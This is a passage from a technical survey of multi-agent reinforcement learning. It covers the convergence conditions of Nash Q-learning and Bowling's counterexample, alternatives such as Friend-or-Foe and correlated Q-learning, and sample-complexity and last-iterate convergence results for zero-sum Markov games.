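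These conditions are hard to satisfy. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Shoham, Powers and Grenager objected that the conditions apply to the intermediate tables throughout learning, which depend on the starting values and on chance. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that a game would meet the conditions, and thought this would be hard to check in advance. They found few natural examples apart from zero-sum games, which always have saddle points, and games in which both players receive the same reward, which always have global optima. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) still adopts the assumption for a convergence theorem and describes it as classical.

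### Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 assumption was looser. It required each stage game to have a global optimum or a saddle point, but not the same type in every game. The proof relied on a lemma that each update brings the estimates closer to the equilibrium Q-values by a factor of at least $\gamma$. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the lemma is false.

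Bowling's game has three states. The first gives no reward and always leads to the second, where each player chooses between two actions. The game then moves to a final state with no further rewards. The table shows the payoffs in the second state and an estimate in which every payoff is off by $e$. The numbers in brackets are for $e = 0.1$.

| Joint action | True payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
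| (1, 1) | $1,\ 1$ (1, 1) | $1+e,\ 1+e$ (1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 2) | $1-2e,\ 1+e$ (0.8, 1.1) | $1-e,\ 1$ (0.9, 1) |
| (2, 1) | $1+e,\ 1-2e$ (1.1, 0.8) | $1,\ 1-e$ (1, 0.9) |
| (2, 2) | $1-e,\ 1-e$ (0.9, 0.9) | $1-2e,\ 1-2e$ (0.8, 0.8) |

With the true payoffs, each player's second action is better whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is (2, 2), which gives each player a payoff of $1-e$. It is a saddle point, since either player would gain if the other deviated. With the estimated payoffs, each player's first action is always better, and the only equilibrium is (1, 1). It gives each player a payoff of $1+e$ and is a global optimum.

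The correct Q-value in the first state is $\gamma(1-e)$. An update based on the estimate gives $\gamma(1+e)$ instead, so the error after the update is

$$\gamma(1+e) - \gamma(1-e) = 2\gamma e.$$

This is larger than the original error $e$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.18. In a zero-sum game, the new error would be at most $\gamma e$, or 0.09.

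Larger payoffs make the jump bigger. Suppose each player gets 10 at (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 2). If they choose different actions, the player who chose action 2 gets 10.1 and the other gets −0.1. The only equilibrium is (2, 2), with payoff 0. An error of 0.1 in each entry, with the same signs as in Bowling's estimate, again moves the equilibrium to (1, 1), where the payoff is 10.1. The update then shrinks the error only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.01.

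The failure occurs because a small error changes which action is better, and so changes how the learner expects the other player to behave. Equilibrium selection is not the cause, since each of these stage games has exactly one equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a change in the opponent's behaviour also affects the learner's value, but the opponent chooses only actions that are good for it and therefore bad for the learner, which keeps the effect within the size of the error.

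Bowling found that the gap in the proof arises when the true stage game has a saddle point and the estimated one has a global optimum. Exchanging the two columns of the table produces the same error, so the opposite case, in which the true game has the global optimum and the estimated one has the saddle point, must also be excluded. Bowling excluded both cases by requiring that either all the estimated and true stage games have a saddle point or all of them have a global optimum. According to Shoham and colleagues, papers by Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman settled the resulting debate over how to state the theorem.

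The repair makes the lemma valid but limits its use. The learner would have to know which property the unknown true game has, and a table that meets the condition may stop meeting it after the next update. In Bowling's view, these limitations "prevent a real guarantee of convergence".

The counterexample refutes the lemma, but the algorithm still converges in this game. Nothing follows the second state, so its Q-values are just rewards, which the learner will eventually estimate correctly. The estimate for the first state then settles on $\gamma(1-e)$. For errors to persist, the game must return to earlier states, so that a wrong equilibrium can affect the estimates that produced it.

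### The grid games

Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two grid games. Two agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and move simultaneously, up, down, left or right. They may enter a shared goal together, but if both try to enter any other square, they stay where they are and each loses one point. Reaching a goal earns 100 points and ends the game. If both agents reach a goal at the same time, each earns 100 points.

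In the first game, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. Each needs four moves, and several pairs of routes avoid a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, both agents can earn $100 \times 0.99^3$, or about 97, which is the most either can get. All the equilibria have the same Q-values.

In the second game, the agents share a goal in the middle of the top row. A barrier above each starting square lets an agent through half the time. The safe route begins with a step into the bottom middle square, but the agents collide if both try it. An agent that takes the safe route while the other tries to cross its barrier arrives in three moves and earns about 98. The other agent arrives at the same time if it gets through and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns about 49 on average.

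This game has three equilibrium Q-functions. In one, agent 1 takes the centre, in another agent 2 does, and in the third both agents randomise. In this mixed equilibrium, each agent tries the centre with probability 0.97, and they collide so often that the value for each is only 49.4. The next table shows the stage game at the start under two of these Q-functions.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Q-values if agent 1 takes the centre | Q-values if both randomise |
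|---|---|---|
| Centre, centre | 96.0, 47.5 | 47.9, 47.9 |
| Centre, barrier | 98.0, 49.0 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| Barrier, centre | 49.0, 98.0 | 49.0, 98.0 |
| Barrier, barrier | 73.3, 61.1 | 61.2, 61.2 |

The first column of Q-values assumes that agent 1 will eventually get the centre, so a collision reduces its return only slightly. Going to the centre is therefore better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best response is to give way. These choices produce the outcome that the Q-values assume. By symmetry, the same holds for the Q-function in which agent 2 takes the centre.

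If each agent learns the Q-function that favours itself, both sets of tables are correct for some equilibrium, and further updates don't change them. Even after a collision, the update target is the penalty plus the discounted value that the agent's tables predict for equilibrium play, rather than the reward the agent will receive. Once exploration stops, both agents try the centre at every move. Each agent's tables predict 98 points, but it loses one point per move forever, for a discounted total of −100.

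The two agents in this example hold different tables, but sharing one may not be enough. The stage game in the last column has two deterministic equilibria as well as the mixed one, so two learners with identical tables could still choose different equilibria, both for their moves and for their updates. Rawat gives this as a cause of divergence. A shared rule, such as always taking the first equilibrium the solver finds, removes the disagreement, but someone has to coordinate the learners in advance. Shoham and colleagues compare such a rule to an "oracle", and ask why players who had one would need learning in order to coordinate.

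Hu and Wellman report that the stage games that arose during learning violated the theorem's conditions in both grid games. Learning still converged consistently in the first game but sometimes failed to converge in the second, for which Zehfroosh and Tanner cite a convergence rate of 79% from the original experiments. The conditions are thus sufficient but not necessary, although two games on nine-square grids are a small sample.

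Zehfroosh and Tanner ran their variant, Delayed Nash Q-learning, 50 times on each game. It starts from the highest possible Q-values, collects 50 samples of a joint action before each attempted update, and accepts only updates that lower the estimate by enough. It converged to an equilibrium in every run, after an average of 445,640 steps in the first game and 485,460 in the second. These runs used a discount factor of 0.8, so comparing them with the 79% does not isolate the effect of the new update rule. The variant's theoretical guarantee requires the same stage-game conditions as the original's.

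Hu and Wellman also compared Nash Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other's actions. Pairs of Nash Q-learners were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than pairs of ordinary Q-learners. Both agents did better when only one used Nash Q-learning than when neither did. An online version that balanced exploration and exploitation improved performance further.

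These results concern coordination between agents whose interests largely agree. Neither grid game has an opponent who gains by making the learner lose, so the comparison provides no evidence about exploitability.

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) reports a later, less favourable test of Nash Q-learning on a game with a single state and two equilibria, one deterministic and one mixed. The algorithm failed to converge to either equilibrium in a significant number of runs, even though there were no transitions between states to learn.

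### Ways round the conditions

Littman proposed Friend-or-Foe Q-learning in 2001, after Bowling's counterexample. The learner is told in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, it values the next state at the largest entry in its own Q-value matrix for that state. Against a foe, it uses the matrix's minimax value, as minimax-Q does. Hu and Wellman's two conditions are exactly the cases in which these two values are equilibrium payoffs.

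Neither version needs to compute a general Nash equilibrium or know the other player's rewards. Both always converge, but they converge to equilibrium values only in the restricted settings. In the true version of Bowling's stage game, the friend rule gives $1+e$, which the learner would receive only if the other player chose an action against its own interest.

Players may learn the right values and still fail to coordinate. Suppose two players each get 2 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Both learn correctly that the game is worth 2, but if one plays the first action and the other the second, both get 0.

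Correlated Q-learning replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part, and neither player gains by disobeying the mediator. Linear programming can find such a distribution, even in general-sum games. A game can have many correlated equilibria, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing one, and the algorithm's designers proposed several.

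In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that their method learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games. But they proved convergence only for certain variants, and only in zero-sum games and games with identical rewards, where Nash Q-learning already had convergence guarantees. Shoham and colleagues also objected that, in practice, the players may have no access to the mediator's signal when they play.

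Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed in 2005 that in some general-sum games, even the correct equilibrium Q-values do not contain enough information to recover an equilibrium policy. Their example has two states, A and B, and two players, also called A and B. Only player A acts in state A, and only player B acts in state B. The acting player may keep the turn or send it to the other player. The discount factor is 3/4.

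| State and action | Reward to player A | Reward to player B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1 | 0 |
| A sends | 0 | 3 |
| B keeps | 3 | 1 |
| B sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If B always keeps the turn, A does best to send it. If A always sends, B does best to send it back to collect the reward of 3 again. If B always sends, A does best to keep, and if A always keeps, B does best to keep.

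The only stationary equilibrium is mixed. Player A sends with probability 2/3, and player B sends with probability 5/12. Player A's Q-values in state A are then 4 for both keeping and sending, so any mixture is equally good judged by these values. But player B's Q-values in that state are 4 if A keeps and 6 if A sends. If A sends with any probability other than 2/3, player B's value for state A is wrong, and B's best action changes. An algorithm that derives the policy from the Q-values alone cannot find this probability.

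Nothing similar can happen in a zero-sum game. If one player is indifferent between two actions, the other player's payoffs for them are also equal, so the choice does not affect the value. For general-sum games, Zinkevich and colleagues suggested seeking cyclic equilibria instead, in which the players rotate through a fixed sequence of policies.

Prasad and colleagues avoid the obstacle by searching for values and policies together. One part of their algorithm estimates the values of the current policies, while another gradually changes the policies. They prove that the algorithm converges when both players use it, assuming play keeps reaching every state whatever the policies. Its stable limit points are the stationary Nash equilibria. The proof gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes.

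Such a bound is unlikely to exist for general-sum games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that computing a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with a single state, when the game is an ordinary matrix game. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class.

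In matrix games, weaker notions of equilibrium remove the difficulty. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by rejecting a mediator's advice before hearing it. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this relaxation does not help if the policy must be stationary. In two-player discounted general-sum games, even approximating such an equilibrium to within a fixed constant is PPAD-hard if the equilibrium condition must hold at every state. If it need not hold at every state, the hardness result depends on an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

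Their proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state, like the example with players A and B. A mediator then has nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete without this restriction, in games where one player controls all the transitions, both players affect the rewards, and each has two actions.

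The difficulty disappears if the policy can depend on the time step as well as the state. When the game is known, one can work backwards from a distant final step, solving one stage game at a time. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also give an efficient learning algorithm for unknown games. But the players obtain a coarse correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium, and they must follow a schedule of changing policies.

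### Why zero-sum games escape

If the game is zero-sum and a Nash Q-learner starts with $Q^2 = -Q^1$, the two tables remain negatives of each other, because the rewards sum to zero and so do the equilibrium payoffs in the targets. The second table is therefore redundant, and every stage game is an ordinary matrix game $M$.

Let $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ be any two equilibria of $M$. The maximiser cannot gain by switching from $x$ to $x'$ against $y$, and the minimiser cannot gain by switching from $y'$ to $y$ against $x'$. Therefore

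$$x^{\top} M y \;\ge\; x'^{\top} M y \;\ge\; x'^{\top} M y'.$$

Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so all three payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium has the same payoff, the value of the matrix game, so the target does not depend on which one the solver returns. Nash Q-learning therefore becomes minimax-Q. A linear program can replace Lemke–Howson, and the learner no longer has to observe the opponent's rewards.

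The players do not need to agree on an equilibrium either, because $x'$ and $y$ also form one. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the value against any opponent. These games are therefore an exception to Shoham and colleagues' objection that a Nash equilibrium strategy has no "prescriptive force" because it is good advice only if the other player follows the same equilibrium.

Recent work often uses the name "Nash Q-learning" for this special case. For example, the algorithm of that name in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) has a single Q-table and solves a zero-sum matrix game at each state. It covers games with a fixed number of steps, and the version analysed in the paper updates every table entry using known rewards and transition probabilities. A convergence guarantee for such an algorithm does not extend to Hu and Wellman's general-sum version.

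The optimal strategies can still be unstable even though the values are not. If the rows of a payoff matrix are $(0.01, 0.01)$ and $(0, 0)$, the maximiser should always play the first row. If an error of 0.01 in each entry swaps the rows, the maximiser should always play the second. The value is 0.01 in both cases, and a maximiser who keeps the old strategy loses only 0.01.

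## How much play tabular learners need, with and without a joint-action table

The convergence theorem for minimax-Q does not specify how long to train or how to explore. Since 2020, researchers have proved sample bounds for related algorithms. A sample bound is an amount of play that is enough, with high probability, to bring the duality gap below a chosen $\epsilon$.

Much of this work replaces discounting with episodes of fixed length. Each episode begins in the same state and lasts $H$ steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The horizon $H$ plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The players keep separate tables for each step, because the best strategy can depend on how many steps remain. In the bounds below, $S$ is the number of states, and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions for the maximiser and the minimiser. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

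### Optimistic exploration

Littman's minimax-Q learner explored by choosing a fixed share of its moves at random. Random moves can take a very long time to reach a state that requires a particular sequence of actions. Optimistic algorithms instead treat whatever the players have rarely tried as promising.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, developed an optimistic version of Nash Q-learning for zero-sum games. For each step, state and joint action, it stores an upper estimate $\overline{Q}$, which starts at $H$, and a lower estimate $\underline{Q}$, which starts at 0. On the $t$-th visit to an entry, the updates are

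$$\overline{Q} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\overline{Q} + \alpha_t\big(r + \overline{V}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \underline{Q} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\underline{Q} + \alpha_t\big(r + \underline{V}(s') - \beta_t\big),$$

where $\overline{V}(s')$ and $\underline{V}(s')$ are the upper and lower values of the next state. The bonus $\beta_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, so it is ten times smaller after 100 visits than after one. The learning rate is $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$. With $H = 10$, the rate at the hundredth visit is 0.1, whereas a plain average would use 0.01. Early targets, which are the most inflated, therefore lose their weight faster. With high probability, the true value of every state stays between the two estimates throughout training.

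The maximiser chooses actions using the upper estimates and the minimiser using the lower ones, so each is optimistic about its own outcome. In the two-by-two game from the first section, with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, suppose the players know every entry except the top right, which they know only to be between −2 and 1.5. The maximiser's matrix then has rows $(2,\ 1.5)$ and $(-1,\ 1)$, so the first row is better against either column. The minimiser's matrix has rows $(2,\ -2)$ and $(-1,\ 1)$, so the second column is the best reply to the first row. The players therefore choose the top-right joint action, the only one whose payoff is still uncertain.

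### Why the algorithm solves for a coarse correlated equilibrium

The two players in this example use different matrices, so they face a general-sum game even though the underlying game is zero-sum. An earlier optimistic algorithm, VI-ULCB, had to find a Nash equilibrium of such a game at every step, a PPAD-hard problem.

Following earlier work by Xie and colleagues, Bai and colleagues instead use the coarse correlated equilibrium from the previous section, a distribution $\pi$ over joint actions that neither player gains by rejecting in advance. With each player using its own estimate, the conditions are

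$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\overline{Q}(a,b) \ge \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\overline{Q}(a',b), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\underline{Q}(a,b) \le \min_{b'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\underline{Q}(a,b').$$

The unknowns are the $AB$ probabilities in $\pi$. Every condition is linear in them, so a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium would also require $\pi$ to be the product of two separate mixed strategies, which is not a linear condition.

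The relaxation does not prevent the players from reaching a Nash equilibrium. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the marginals of $\pi$, meaning the mixed strategies that result from looking at each player's action alone. Let $\overline{V}$ and $\underline{V}$ be the expected values of $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ under $\pi$. If the true stage game $Q^*$ lies between the two estimates, then

$$\max_a Q^*(a,\nu) \le \max_a \overline{Q}(a,\nu) \le \overline{V}, \qquad \min_b Q^*(\mu,b) \ge \min_b \underline{Q}(\mu,b) \ge \underline{V}.$$

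The duality gap of $(\mu,\nu)$ in the stage game is therefore at most $\overline{V} - \underline{V}$. As the two estimates get closer, the marginals approach a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

During training, the players must draw their actions jointly from $\pi$. This is easy when one program controls both sides, but two players who learn separately cannot use the algorithm.

### From accurate values to a policy

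Over $K$ episodes, the upper and lower values at the starting state differ on average by at most order $\sqrt{H^5SAB/K}$. Optimistic Nash Q-learning therefore learns the value of the game to within $\epsilon$ in about $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

The policies it plays during training need not be close to an equilibrium. Each Q-estimate is a weighted average of targets from earlier episodes, and each target depends on the strategies the players held for later steps at the time. The estimate therefore reflects the value of continuing with those old strategies rather than the current ones.

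Bai and colleagues get around this by replaying the old strategies. Their "certified" policy for the maximiser works as follows.

1. Pick one of the $K$ training episodes at random.
2. At the current step, draw an action from the mixed strategy the learner held in that episode.
3. Observe the opponent's action, and look up the earlier visits on which the same joint action occurred in the same state and at the same step.
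4. Pick one of those visits, using the weights from the Q-update, and continue with the strategy from that episode.

This pair of policies has a duality gap of at most $\epsilon$ after the same order of episodes, $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$. However, each player must store its strategies from every training episode, and its actions depend on the history of play as well as the current state. A best response to such a policy may also need memory, so a challenger whose actions depend only on the current state, like Littman's, could fail to exploit a weakness.

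Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, avoid the mixture by learning a model. Their algorithm, Nash-VI, estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each joint action leads to each next state. Before every episode, it uses these probabilities to recompute all the upper and lower estimates, working backwards from the last step. The estimates then refer to the current policies, and with high probability they bracket what those policies earn against best responses. At the end, Nash-VI returns the marginals from the episode in which the upper and lower estimates at the starting state were closest, which give each player a single mixed strategy at each state and step.

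Nash-VI needs about $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $H^4S^2AB/\epsilon^2$ for VI-ULCB. It removes a factor of $S$ by adding a small second bonus, proportional to the expected gap between the upper and lower values at the next step, which allows the main bonus to be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. It removes a factor of $H$ by basing the main bonus on the estimated variance of the next value rather than on its largest possible range.

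The full bound has another term, $H^3S^2AB/\epsilon$, which is smaller than the headline term only if $\epsilon$ is below about $1/S$. In a game with 760 states, like Littman's soccer, the headline rate therefore applies only to gaps $\epsilon$ below about 0.0013, while total rewards can be as large as $H$. Nash-VI also solves a linear program for every state and step before each episode, and its model has up to $HS^2AB$ entries.

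### The product AB against the sum A + B

The best known lower bound is $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. It follows from the single-agent bound, because if the minimiser has no influence on the game, the maximiser faces an ordinary decision process, which takes at least $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes to learn. Reversing the roles gives the same bound with $B$ in place of $A$.

Both algorithms above have $AB$ in their bounds because they fill a table with an entry for every joint action. Bai and colleagues' second algorithm, Nash V-learning, has no such table, and its bound is $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$. If each player has 50 actions, the joint-action table has 2,500 entries per state and step, while $A+B$ is 100. A follow-up paper, *V-Learning* (2021), lowered the Nash V-learning bound to $H^5S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2$.

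The third column below shows the factor that multiplies $S/\epsilon^2$ for a game with ten steps and 50 actions each.

| Algorithm | Episodes needed | Factor for $H=10$, $A=B=50$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ | 250 million | Mixture of past policies |
| Nash V-learning (2020 bound) | $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ | 100 million | Mixture of past policies |
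| V-learning (2021 bound) | $H^5S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2$ | 5 million | Mixture of past policies |
| Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ | 2.5 million | One policy per player |
| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ | 0.1 million | |

Even with 50 actions each, Nash-VI has the smallest bound in this example, because its better dependence on the horizon outweighs its worse dependence on the actions. The 2021 bound for V-learning is lower only when $H^2$ is less than the smaller of $A$ and $B$, which limits episodes to seven steps with 50 actions each and to two steps with the five actions of the soccer game. The omitted constants could shift these limits, and every entry except the last is a worst-case guarantee, so the table does not predict which algorithm would learn fastest on a given game.

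Later work has improved the dependence on $H$ without learning a model. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) does this for Q-learning by splitting the estimate of future value into a reference value and a small correction. The reference comes from the point in training where the upper and lower estimates were closest. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports a better dependence on $H$ than Nash V-learning. It describes Nash V-learning's dependence on $S$, $A$ and $B$ as optimal.

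According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm called Q-FTRL matches the lower bound for two-player zero-sum games, up to logarithmic factors. Q-FTRL relies on a simulator that can start from any state, so it does not have to explore by playing. For learning from actual play, the book still describes V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal.

### How Nash V-learning avoids the table

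Nash V-learning gives each player a separate bandit algorithm at every state and step. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and learns only from the payoff of each action it chooses. The maximiser stores an upper value for the state, a running loss for each of its own actions, a visit count and a mixed strategy. After playing $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, it does the following:

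1. It moves $\overline{V}(s)$ towards $r + \overline{V}(s')$ plus a bonus.
2. It computes a loss for $a$: the shortfall $H - r - \overline{V}(s')$, divided by roughly the probability with which it chose $a$.
3. It averages this loss into the running loss for $a$, and averages a loss of zero into the other actions.
4. It sets its new strategy so that an action's probability falls exponentially with its running loss.

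Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely the player tries some actions. The player records a loss for an action with probability 0.1 about one tenth of the time, so each loss is weighted about ten times. The minimiser runs a mirrored version of the algorithm with lower values. In the published pseudocode, the learner observes the opponent's action but doesn't use it in any update.

To see why this can work, consider a single matrix game $M$ played many times. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average strategies and $u$ the maximiser's average payoff. Suppose neither player could have done better by more than $\delta$ per round with any fixed action. This shortfall is the player's average regret. Then

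$$\max_x x^{\top}M\bar{y} \le u + \delta, \qquad \min_y \bar{x}^{\top}My \ge u - \delta,$$

so the duality gap of the average strategies is at most $2\delta$. The maximiser's average regret after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{A/t}$, however many actions the opponent has. To bring both players' regret below $\delta$ therefore takes about $(A+B)/\delta^2$ rounds, rather than a number that grows with $AB$.

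The argument works at each state and step because the value at step $h$ depends only on values at step $h+1$. Estimates at the last step depend only on rewards, so they settle first, followed by those one step earlier. The bonuses cover the remaining error. The final policy is again a replay of old strategies, but the player only has to look up earlier visits to the same state, so it does not need to see the opponent's actions when playing it either.

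Bai and colleagues proved that it is computationally hard to extend the regret argument from separate states to whole policies, an extension that would also protect a learner against opponents that follow some other algorithm. A polynomial-time learner with low regret against every opponent would also solve learning parity with noise, which cryptographers use because they believe it has no efficient solution. The difficulty arises even with two states and two actions each, because the opponent's actions can depend on the history in a complicated way that the learner would have to work out. V-learning avoids this problem because its guarantee covers only games in which both players run the algorithm.

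### Why values move slowly in discounted games

A discounted game that continues indefinitely has no last step at which the estimates can settle first. Play can return to the same state, so the state's value depends on strategies that themselves depend on that value. If the value estimates change as fast as the strategies do, each player is trying to solve a matrix game whose payoffs keep changing.

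Decentralised Q-learning, which Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, introduced, handles this by updating at two speeds. Each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. It need not know that the game is zero-sum, or even that an opponent exists. It stores a value $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions, a separate value $v(s)$ for each state, and a count of visits. At each step it makes two updates:

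$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a \mid s)}\big(r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a)\big), \qquad v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta\Big(\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,q(s,a') - v(s)\Big).$$

The fraction $\alpha/\pi(a \mid s)$ is capped at 1. The strategy $\pi$ gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ tends to zero, so $v$ eventually changes much more slowly than $q$ and $\pi$. Over short periods the players then play a nearly fixed matrix game, and each can see from $q$ how its actions fare against the opponent's current strategy.

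The temperature also lets the players derive mixed strategies from action values, which ordinary Q-learning cannot do. In the two-by-two game at $\tau = 0.1$, the second action's value has to be only about 0.04 higher than the first's to produce the equilibrium mixture of 2/5 and 3/5. However, the players settle slightly away from the equilibrium unless the temperature falls to zero.

Sayin and colleagues proved that when both players use this rule, the values $v(s)$ converge with probability one to the true values of the game, and a weighted average of each player's strategies converges to an equilibrium policy. For exact convergence, the temperature must fall to zero and every state must remain reachable whatever actions the players take. If the temperature stays above zero, some sequence of actions need only lead from any state to any other, but the players reach only a neighbourhood of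 the equilibrium. The method is also rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense.

The theorem gives no rate, and convergence could be extremely slow under the recommended schedules. Sayin and colleagues ran 20 simulations on games with five states, three actions per player and $\gamma = 0.6$. In the version with a vanishing temperature, $\tau$ starts at 0.07 and falls with the logarithm of the number of visits. By their formula, it is still 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values in the simulations, but the temperature was effectively fixed at a low value. The two speeds are also less separate than the theory suggests. With the step sizes from the simulations, $\beta$ is still half as large as $\alpha$ after 1,000 visits.

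### Rates for learners that see only their own payoffs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, obtained a convergence rate by separating the updates more sharply. Each player stores $q(s,a)$, $v(s)$ and an explicit policy. During an inner loop of $K$ steps, $v$ stays fixed, $q$ tracks how the player's actions fare against the opponent, and the policy moves more slowly towards the softmax strategy based on $q$. At the end of the loop, the player replaces $v(s)$ with the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under its policy, so the outer loop approximates Shapley's value iteration.

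Each player computes $v$ from its own experience, so the two players' values may not sum to zero. When they don't, the matrix games in the inner loop are not exactly zero-sum. Chen and colleagues show that this discrepancy shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in each outer loop, apart from the error in $q$.

Their bound is of order $1/\epsilon^2$ samples "up to a smoothing bias", an additional error that is proportional to the temperature and that more training does not remove. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes other terms in the bound extremely large. In a matrix game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the temperature must be about 0.07 to bring the bias term, $2\tau \log 2$, down to 0.1. The guaranteed minimum probability of an action is then $1/(e^{2/\tau}+1)$, or about one in a trillion, and the permitted ratio of the policy's step size to that of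 $q$ shrinks with the cube of this probability.

In a sequel, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the earlier bound does not imply a polynomial number of samples for an actual Nash equilibrium. To fix this, they mix a small amount of uniformly random play into the softmax strategy. No action's probability can then fall below a fixed fraction of the exploration rate, which removes the exponential terms. The new bound is of order $\epsilon^{-8}$ and applies to the last iterate.

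### The October 2026 last-iterate result

A bound of order $\epsilon^{-8}$ means that halving the duality gap takes 256 times as much play. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) reduced this factor to 16. "Bandit feedback" means that each player sees the states, its own actions and its own payoffs, but not the opponent's actions.

Zhang compares the result with earlier ones from the sequel by Chen and colleagues, a 2021 algorithm by Wei and colleagues, and a 2023 algorithm by Cai and colleagues. In the table, $t$ is the number of moves played and $\nu$ is any fixed positive number.

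| Algorithm | Policies covered | Duality gap | Extra play to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | Final policy, with high probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Final policy, on average over runs | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Every policy played, with high probability | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | More than 512 times |
| Zhang (2026) | Every policy played, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |

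Cai and colleagues' result is the closest comparison because it rests on the same assumptions and also covers the policies at every round. Their algorithm uses one value estimate both to average out noise and to define the matrix games that the players are learning. Updating this estimate more slowly makes the games more stable but also makes the estimate lag. Zhang's algorithm, Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), uses two estimates instead.

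Each player stores a policy, a fast estimate $z(s)$ and a slow estimate $w(s)$. The slow estimate defines the payoffs of the matrix games. Training proceeds in rounds, which Zhang calls covers, and each round ends when play has visited every state.

1. During a cover, $w$ and the temperature stay fixed. After each move, the player forms a target from the reward and $w(s')$, and averages it into $z(s)$.
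2. It also adjusts its policy at $s$ using the payoff it received. A penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero keeps it trying every action.
3. At the end of the cover, each $w(s)$ moves a small, capped distance towards $z(s)$.
4. The temperature falls, but more slowly if $z$ and $w$ are still far apart.

Waiting for every state keeps the payoffs at a rarely visited state from changing many times between visits. Both players compute $z$ and $w$ from the same states and rewards, so their estimates remain identical and the matrix games stay zero-sum, unlike in the dynamics of Chen and colleagues. The exponent comes from the cap in step 3. To keep the policies on track, the step size for $w$ must shrink with the fourth power of the temperature, so reaching temperature $\tau$ takes a number of covers proportional to $\tau^{-4}$. The duality gap is proportional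 to $\tau$, which gives the rate $t^{-1/4}$.

This exponent can't be improved much. Zhang cites a lower bound of the same order by Fiegel and colleagues (2025), which measures error in mean square and holds even for matrix games when the players learn separately and see only their own payoffs. Mixtures of past policies need about $\epsilon^{-2}$ episodes. Ignoring game-dependent factors, reaching a duality gap of 0.01 would take about 10,000 episodes for a mixture, but 100 million moves for the policy in play.

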